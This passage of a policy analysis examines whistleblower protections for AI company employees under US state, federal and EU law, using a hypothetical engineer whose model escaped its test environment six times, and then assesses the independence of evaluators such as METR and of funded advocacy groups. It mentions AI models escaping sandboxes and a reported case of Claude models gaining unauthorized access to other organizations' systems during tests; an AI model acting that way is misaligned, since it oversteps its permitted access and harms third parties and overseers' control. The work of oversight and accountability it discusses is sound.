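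SB 53 also makes section 1102.5 more useful, because a large developer now breaks the law if it departs from its published safety framework. If the company had promised in its framework to stop testing whenever a model got online, and then didn't, the engineer or the colleague who maintains the servers could report that as a violation, however small the likely damage. But employees have fewer violations to report if the company writes a vaguer framework.

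### New York and Illinois

The engineer would have a better case in New York. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken a law. It also covers former employees and many individual contractors. Before going to a public body, employees generally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer, which the engineer has already done.

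Illinois uses a similar standard and includes dangers to the company's own employees. LawAI notes that the standard applies to employees throughout the state, not just those at AI companies, and requires only a good-faith belief.

The engineer could still struggle to show that hacking endangers public health or safety. A model that shut down a hospital's computers would clearly endanger people, but one that stole files from a software company might only cost the company money. So the engineer should explain which systems the model could reach and who could get hurt. A log of six escapes through a known flaw is specific evidence, but a general fear that future models will escape probably isn't.

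### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers more kinds of people than the American laws do, including contractors, volunteers and unpaid trainees. It also protects some people who go to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. Gitau and colleagues say the EU's AI Office has the world's first whistleblowing channel that specializes in AI.

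The engineer would still need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a developer that ignored repeated escapes might breach that duty. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Each EU country also applies the directive through its own law, so it would probably give an engineer in Dublin more protection than one in San Francisco.

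### Securities law before and after a stock-market listing

Securities law protects investors, but it can help the engineer if the company has misled investors about a danger. Suppose the company told them that its models couldn't leave their test environments. The six escapes would suggest that the claim was false, and the engineer could report a possible fraud.

If the company is private, the engineer can rely on the Dodd-Frank Act, which forbids retaliation against people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. The engineer must make the report in writing before the retaliation happens. An engineer who tells only a manager has no protection under this law.

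Once a company is publicly traded, section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees who report suspected fraud to a supervisor or a member of Congress. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its employees don't have it.

A listing can also give employees more to report, because a public company must regularly describe its business and risks to investors, and employees can compare those descriptions with what they see at work. But Anthropic has already warned investors that AI could cause human extinction, so an employee could hardly accuse it of hiding the general danger. The engineer would need to point to a more specific falsehood, such as a filing that described escapes as a possibility when six had already happened.

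### Federal contractors

The engineer might have another option if the company sells AI to the government. Federal law protects contractors' employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But a court might require the danger to have some connection to the government contract.

In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would strengthen this protection for cases in which a federal official orders a contractor to retaliate, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The bill was on the House's schedule for 30 November, according to Newsroom America (2026).

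The table assumes that the engineer works in the place each law covers.

| Law | People it covers | What they must report | Protected recipients | Main remedies | Does it help the engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Employees | A suspected violation of law | Government agencies; managers or internal investigators | Reinstatement, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000 | No |
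| California SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers or internal investigators | Court orders, legal fees | Only if the risk meets the threshold |
| New York section 740 | Current and former employees, many individual contractors | A violation, or a substantial and specific public danger | Supervisors, public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | Yes, if it threatens health or safety |
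| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | A violation, or a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, government agencies | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | Yes, if it threatens health or safety |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, volunteers and others | A breach of EU law | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the public | Compensation and other remedies under national law | Doubtful before release |
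| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC | A possible securities violation | SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay; a separate reward is possible | Only if the company misled investors |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | Staff of public companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | Only if the company misled investors |
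| Federal contractor laws | Contractors' employees | Contract-related wrongdoing, or a substantial and specific public danger | Inspectors general, Congress, certain managers and others | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | Perhaps, if the company has federal contracts |

### Reporting inside the company

Many employees prefer to report a problem internally first, as half the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 cases did. SB 53 requires large developers to give the employees it covers an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks and breaches of the law. The company must update the employee who made the report each month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

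In the engineer's case, this could take the test results past the managers who accepted the risk, but the directors could still agree with those managers. Anonymity may not help much either, because if only four people had seen the test results, a manager could easily guess who made the report.

Companies have created their own reporting channels. Anthropic's 2025 safety framework promised employees an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework and protection from retaliation. But an engineer who thinks the framework is too weak has no breach to report. Publicly traded companies must also provide a confidential channel for complaints about accounting, but that channel wouldn't cover a dangerous model unless the model affected the accounts.

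Insiders who are unsure whether a danger is serious can anonymously ask independent experts through the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit run by Karl Koch, without revealing confidential information. The engineer could describe the six escapes in general terms and ask how worrying they are. A well-informed answer might later help show that the engineer's belief was reasonable.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

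Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the Act also covers security weaknesses that could let a foreign government or criminals steal a model. In their example, which is much like the engineer's, a company releases a model that could carry out devastating cyberattacks and misrepresents its safety tests. Even then, it is unclear whether the company has broken any law, but under the Act an employee wouldn't have to settle that question before reporting the danger to the government.

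Federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for government employees for decades, so courts have experience interpreting it. The phrase sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so $40 million in damage could be enough. The mention of national security also makes it easier to report a cyberattack that wouldn't injure anyone.

The engineer could go to a manager, an internal investigator, the US attorney general, a regulator, the police or a member of Congress. If the company retaliated, the engineer would have to show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the retaliation, but not that it was the only reason. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for other losses.

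The Act would stop companies from using contracts to take away these rights. It would also let employees bring a retaliation claim in court even if they had agreed in advance to arbitration, a private process that can keep the dispute out of public view.

The bill's reference to a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger could leave the engineer without protection. The company could argue that its managers responded by studying the results and judging the risk acceptable. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase, which has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. If it stays, the engineer would have to prove both that the danger was substantial and that the response was inadequate.

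Bullock and Arnold think the Act would place little burden on companies, because it would only require them not to punish people who make lawful reports. Even Martin Casado and Dean Ball, who are sceptical of much AI regulation, reacted favourably to the whistleblower protections in SB 53 while it was still a bill. If the burden is small, a company's support for such a law would be weak evidence that it puts safety before profit.

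### Progress in Congress

The Act has support from both parties but has moved slowly. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, reports that 22 groups wrote to the Senate committee responsible for the bill in June 2025. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists six cosponsors and no action since the Senate sent the bill to that committee in May 2025.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, tried to add nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their 24 June amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning they had submitted it but the Senate hadn't taken it up. Three weeks later, a vote to move towards debating the defence bill needed 60 votes and failed by 50 to 46, as LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records.

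The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated defence bill on 8 December, based on its own June version and the version the House passed in July. The committee had finished its version before Grassley and Coons submitted their amendment, so the final bill could include the protections only if negotiators added them or the House version already had something similar. The committee's announcement doesn't mention AI whistleblowers. Neither the stand-alone Act nor the defence bill had become law when the committee released the text.

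### Agreements that deter people from reporting

The Act would prevent a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against someone who had made a protected report. Sayidali and colleagues object that this helps only people who have already taken the risk of reporting. An engineer who has signed a broad agreement may still keep quiet for fear of an expensive lawsuit.

They want Congress to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which bans agreements that impede reports to the agency. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. If a similar rule covered AI dangers, the engineer could show a regulator the agreement before deciding whether to report anything else.

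The rule alone wouldn't change companies' habits, since many still use unenforceable agreements despite the SEC's fines. Regulators would need enough staff to examine contracts, and the penalties would have to exceed what companies gain from employees' silence.

### Testers who aren't on the payroll

Many of the people who test frontier models don't work for the developer. If the engineer works for an independent organization that tests the model without payment, the Act might not apply, because the developer hasn't hired the engineer as an employee or a contractor. Academics and volunteers who look for flaws in models have the same problem. A developer can also punish them by cutting off their access to its models.

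Gitau and colleagues want the Act to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They also want testers to be able to sue in federal court if the Labor Department's complaint process doesn't suit them. Developers would still need to be able to remove testers who misuse a model, but the law could forbid removing someone for reporting a danger.

Narrow definitions have left whistleblowers unprotected before. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Grassley and another senator that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that it also protects employees of a public company's contractors.

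### Shares and visas

Sayidali and colleagues criticize the Act for leaving unclear whether cancelling an employee's shares counts as retaliation, although OpenAI had threatened to cancel Daniel Kokotajlo's. Courts also disagree about how to compensate people for shares they haven't yet earned. According to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues, median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity.

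Suppose a company fires an engineer with that pay, half of it in shares, and cancels another $2 million of vested shares. (The dismissal and the vested shares are invented.) The engineer is out of work for a year and loses about $2.56 million in total. If a court doubled only the cash part of the year's pay, the engineer would recover about $557,000, or 22% of the loss. A court might also order the company to return the vested shares, but the engineer couldn't be sure of that when deciding whether to report.

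Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence to the Act expressly defining taking back equity as retaliation. Gitau and colleagues would include equity in double back pay. The uncertainty is greatest at private companies, where nobody knows exactly what the shares are worth. Once a company is listed, a court can at least start from the market price.

Foreign employees can lose even more, because many need their employer to sponsor their visa, and a dismissal could force them to leave the country before a court hears their case. Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing sponsorship because of a report should count as retaliation. Employees who could show that this had probably happened would be allowed to stay and work for up to two years, and the government could renew that permission while their complaint was pending.

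### Fines and rewards

The Act would make a company compensate the employee but wouldn't impose a separate fine. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and criminal penalties for managers who deliberately retaliate. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter pace for a full year, the maximum fine under this proposal would be about $670 million per violation.

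A fine that large would get executives' attention, but it could also make companies afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever raised a concern. California's 90-day presumption could add to the problem, because an employee who expected to be fired for poor work could report a danger first. The company could rebut the presumption, so good records of the employee's performance would matter.

Financial rewards could encourage people to report even when they expect their careers to suffer. The SEC generally pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. Bullock and Arnold report that by mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, an average of about $5 million each. People outside a company can also qualify for SEC awards, so a similar programme could reward unpaid testers.

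Copying the SEC's percentages wouldn't achieve much under current AI laws. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a 30% share of each fine would be at most $300,000, roughly what an Anthropic engineer earns in equity in a year. The engineer with the worrying test result would get nothing, because the company has broken no law and so would pay no fine. Congress would need a source of money other than fines to reward people who report dangers that break no law.

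### Protecting trade secrets

LawAI warns that if whistleblower law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model or research by hiring an employee who had access to it.

Federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. New York law might forbid a company to fire an engineer for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but the company might still be able to sue over the trade secrets in the report.

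The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects only reports made to government officials or people inside the company, which reduces the risk of leaks. LawAI suggests also setting up a hotline or special office that can handle secret information securely. The engineer could then give investigators the test logs without showing hackers how the model escaped.

These limits leave people without protection if the government ignores their reports. Gitau and colleagues would therefore protect public disclosures in three situations: when earlier reports had brought no adequate action, when the danger was imminent and serious, or when an official report would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. Classified information would remain off limits. The third condition could cause the most disputes, because many employees who distrust their company will believe a report would be futile. A narrower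 law could let the engineer publicly describe the danger but not the flaw that the model used.

### Whistleblower protection and pre-emption

The draft Great American AI Act combined whistleblower protections with a ban on enforcing many state AI laws, and opponents of the draft rejected that trade. Gitau and colleagues want federal protection to build on state laws instead. As drafted, Grassley's Act would protect employees who report violations of federal AI rules but not those who report violations of SB 53, so Gitau and colleagues ask Congress to cover violations of state AI laws too.

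Pre-emption could take away some of the protection employees already have. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its published safety framework, so section 1102.5 protects any employee in California who reports it for doing so. If Congress overrode that duty without replacing it, the same report might no longer concern a violation of law, and section 1102.5 might not protect the employee. A federal whistleblower law would help only if it covered the same danger.

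Supporters of whistleblower protection may no longer need to accept pre-emption of state laws to get a federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and that none would override stronger state laws.

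## How independent the outside advocates and evaluators are

Employees who report a danger need someone outside the company to act on it. People who favour outside pressure expect advocacy groups, evaluators and academic researchers to help. Some of these outsiders take money from AI companies or their investors, and evaluators usually need a company's permission to do their work, so the outsiders may be less independent than people who favour outside pressure assume.

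Four questions help to judge how independent an outsider is:

1. Who pays? A group may soften its criticism to keep a donor or a client.
2. Who can withdraw access? A company that lets an evaluator study its unreleased models can also stop doing so.
3. Who controls publication? If a company can delete passages or block a report, readers may see only the findings it accepts.
4. Who holds shares? People who own part of a company, or hope to receive some of its shares, lose money when the price falls.

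An outsider with a conflict of interest can still be right, so it also matters whether they have ever published something the company disliked.

### Advocacy groups and their donors

Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026, possibly as much as half of what the group had raised by the summer. The gift can influence the group without any instructions from Anthropic, because staff who hope for another one know which policies the company likes. The group and the company both want stronger safeguards, so the group's campaigns for safeguards reveal little about its independence. A campaign for something Anthropic opposes, such as a general pause, would reveal more.

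Anthropic may simply have chosen a group that already agreed with it. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial selection" when companies do it with scientists. A company funds people whose views suit it and then leaves them alone. Suppose five advocacy groups want audits and five want a halt, and each has $1 million. If a company gives $20 million to one of the groups that want audits, that side goes from half of the money to 83% of it, although nobody has changed their mind. (These figures are invented.)

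Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Coefficient Giving's primary funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties don't show that Coefficient Giving favours Anthropic in its grants. But the many groups that depend on its funding have a reason to avoid offending it, so they may all be cautious about Anthropic.

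Anthropic's founders could soon become much larger donors. The seven founders' holdings were worth about $139 billion at the listing price, and they have pledged to give away 80%, or roughly $111 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety groups, the groups would receive about $1.1 billion. By comparison, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, a large sum for a nonprofit in this field.

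Groups that hope for some of this money may hesitate to criticize Anthropic long before they receive any. If the founders donate shares instead of cash, the recipients will also want the price to stay high until they sell. Recipients could avoid this by selling immediately. The founders could also let people with no ties to Anthropic choose the recipients, and commit the money several years ahead so that nobody has to please the founders to get the next payment. The founders can give the shares away without losing voting control of the company.

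A group that refuses all money from people with a stake in AI may be unable to afford the staff to follow every bill, while AI companies have plenty.

Advocacy groups and companies may also hire the same lobbyists. By one account, in 2024 several lobbyists at a single firm represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws. The account doesn't name the firm or the lobbyists, and the claim is unconfirmed. Federal lobbying reports list each client and the people who lobbied for it, so comparing the two clients' 2024 reports would show whether the claim is true.

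Even if true, this is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the group, since outside lobbyists often have many clients and the clients decide what to ask for. It would matter more on issues where the two disagreed. The Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047 that year and OpenAI opposed it, but SB 1047 was a California bill, and lobbyists in Washington may not have worked on it.

### Evaluators who depend on access

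METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took no payment from Anthropic for its latest review, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units by which companies charge for their models. Other developers have also given it tokens. Gyges argues that an organization that accepts tokens worth millions of dollars isn't financially independent. That is partly right, because METR would have to find the money to replace them. But it can't pay salaries with tokens, so it could survive without them more easily than a business could without its main client.

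Access gives a company more power over METR than tokens do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR can't be fully independent operationally, because it needs a developer's permission to study unreleased models. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, has a business partnership with the company.

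That autumn, a small METR team spent 11 weeks using this kind of access to study whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, although other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

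Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers".

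That reason is plausible and partly about safety, because a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help less careful companies do the same. Withholding it would also protect Anthropic's lead. Outsiders can't tell whether each deletion was necessary, since only Anthropic and METR have seen the material. A government official could tell if they had the right to read it and overrule the company. METR did have the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much is missing.

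### What METR found that outsiders couldn't

METR's access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but said the gain was less than double. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

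The public statement was true but left out how close the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic report for inadequately supporting its conclusion about the same kind of risk. METR is therefore willing to publish criticism of a company whose permission it needs.

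Preparing for an outside inspection can also help a company find problems it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. While gathering records for METR in August, staff found transcripts that their first search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. METR's agreement to investigate all four lasts eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but both sides have to agree to any extension, so the company could refuse one.

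### Silent exits and vetoes

The terms of earlier reviews gave companies more control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

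A veto can mislead the public because nobody sees the reviews it stops. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, three of them harsh, and a company blocks two of the harsh ones. Readers see eight reviews, of which one is harsh, so the share of harsh reviews appears to be 12.5% instead of 30%. (These figures are invented, and there is no evidence that Anthropic has blocked a METR review.)

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot in early 2026 that tried to make outside evaluation more independent. None of them could veto the final report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that any company could have left partway through without the public being told, as long as it left before approving the use of its private information. The report also says that the evaluators' need for good relationships with the companies affected their judgment. They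 set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor very relevant. They also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although customers and lawmakers might find these useful.

METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes them easier to trust. But its admission is also some of the best evidence that dependence on access changes what evaluators publish, because METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

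Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has only about 35 employees, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff. The rules for financial auditors would probably forbid some of these relationships. Like Karpf, Gyges objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, and adds that a bank can't send its supervisors away. This is a good argument against treating METR as a regulator, but it doesn't show that METR's findings are worthless. METR has published several that Anthropic probably would have preferred to avoid.

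One improvement would be to have someone other than a company's managers commission the review. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so for the August report.

### What the Illinois audits may change

Illinois will require yearly audits starting in 2028. A developer that dislikes its auditor's findings will be able to hire a different auditor the following year, but it can't legally refuse to be audited. Auditors will therefore have more secure access than METR, which relies on agreements that companies can decline to renew and may have little legal protection if they do.

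But Bullock expects the auditors to be lenient because they will depend on developers for their fees. Illinois could reduce this problem by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

The audits may also be narrower than voluntary reviews like METR's. An auditor who checks whether Anthropic followed its own safety framework doesn't have to estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's research, or compare the public version of a risk report with the private one. Voluntary reviews will therefore still be useful after the audits begin.

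### Researchers and undisclosed ties

Officials and campaigners also rely on academic research, and readers often assume that university scientists have no stake in the results. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, tested this assumption on 295 papers about social media in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken money from one of them, or collaborated with its employees. They counted only ties within each journal's disclosure period, which ranged from three to five years.

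They found such ties in 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned of a tie from the paper itself in only 20% of all the papers. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

The ties were concentrated among prominent scientists. Only 21% of authors had any, but most who published often in these journals did. Editors with recent ties handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors, and none of those papers mentioned the editors' ties.

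The 49% measures how many papers should have carried a disclosure, but a tie doesn't prove bias. A scientist who wrote one paper with a Microsoft employee counts as having a tie, even if the next paper criticizes Microsoft. The figure may also be too low, because companies don't announce all their grants. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

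Industry ties were more common in papers on how people share misinformation than in papers on how platforms work. This is consistent with companies preferring research that blames users instead of products, but it could also reflect which data the companies were willing to share. The researchers don't claim to have proved the cause.

### How far this applies to AI

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper that AI research has the same weaknesses as social media research. Companies control much of the data, fund academics and can keep their own unwelcome findings secret. But the percentages for social media don't necessarily apply to AI.

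AI companies' employees write much of the research on AI safety. Their papers usually name their employer, but readers usually can't see how many shares an author owns, or whether a university co-author received free computing power. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one author from industry in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. Only 8% of the social media papers had a company employee as an author.

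Researchers can download open-weight AI models and study them without anyone's permission, whereas only a social media company can run an experiment across its whole platform. To study unreleased frontier models, though, outsiders depend on AI companies at least as much as social media researchers depend on the platforms.

No comparable count of undisclosed ties seems to exist for AI safety research. The nearest example is the call for evidence-based AI policy that Casper and colleagues criticized, in which five of seventeen authors had undisclosed industry ties, but one article isn't enough to tell how common the problem is. Researchers could find out by comparing the disclosures in a year's AI safety papers with the authors' jobs, grants, free tokens and shares over the previous five years.

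*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper produced partly by the research organization RAND, gives an example of useful disclosure. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. They name the company and list the recommendations that could bring it more business, such as standards for security tests and audits. They add that Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop behind the recommendations. Another author gives similar details about a start-up he co-founded.

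RAND sent this statement to the paper's reviewers before they began and asked them whether the method could have favoured the authors' companies and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The reviewers also had to disclose their own ties. The statement is much more helpful than a line saying that an author "works in the AI industry", because readers can see who might profit from security tests, which the paper ranks among the most cost-effective priorities. However, the statement doesn't discuss the interests of Palo Alto Networks, which employs one author and also sells AI security products.

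### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can also make it harder for outsiders who take none of their money to stay independent. In 2025, during Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop OpenAI from restructuring, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News.

One subpoena went to Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

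OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the lawsuit. He said this raised fair questions about who was funding the group, and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Calvin said Musk didn't fund Encode, and he accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, which was also subpoenaed, wrote that he would have told OpenAI that Musk wasn't paying him if it had asked.

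OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk's money, because he owned a competing company and had once given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena. But OpenAI also asked for messages to legislators about a safety bill, which had little to do with a dispute over its structure. The breadth of the request supports the groups' view that OpenAI wanted more than the names of their donors, although lawyers often ask for more than they need. Some of OpenAI's own staff were also uncomfortable, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

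A subpoena can discourage criticism even if the group that receives it never hands over a document. In a hypothetical case, a $50,000 legal bill for responding would take a tenth of a nonprofit's $500,000 annual budget but would be negligible for OpenAI. Former employees may also stop talking to a group if they think the company could obtain their messages. Groups can't prevent such demands, but those that publish their large donors in advance can answer fair questions about their funding without exposing the people who confide in them.
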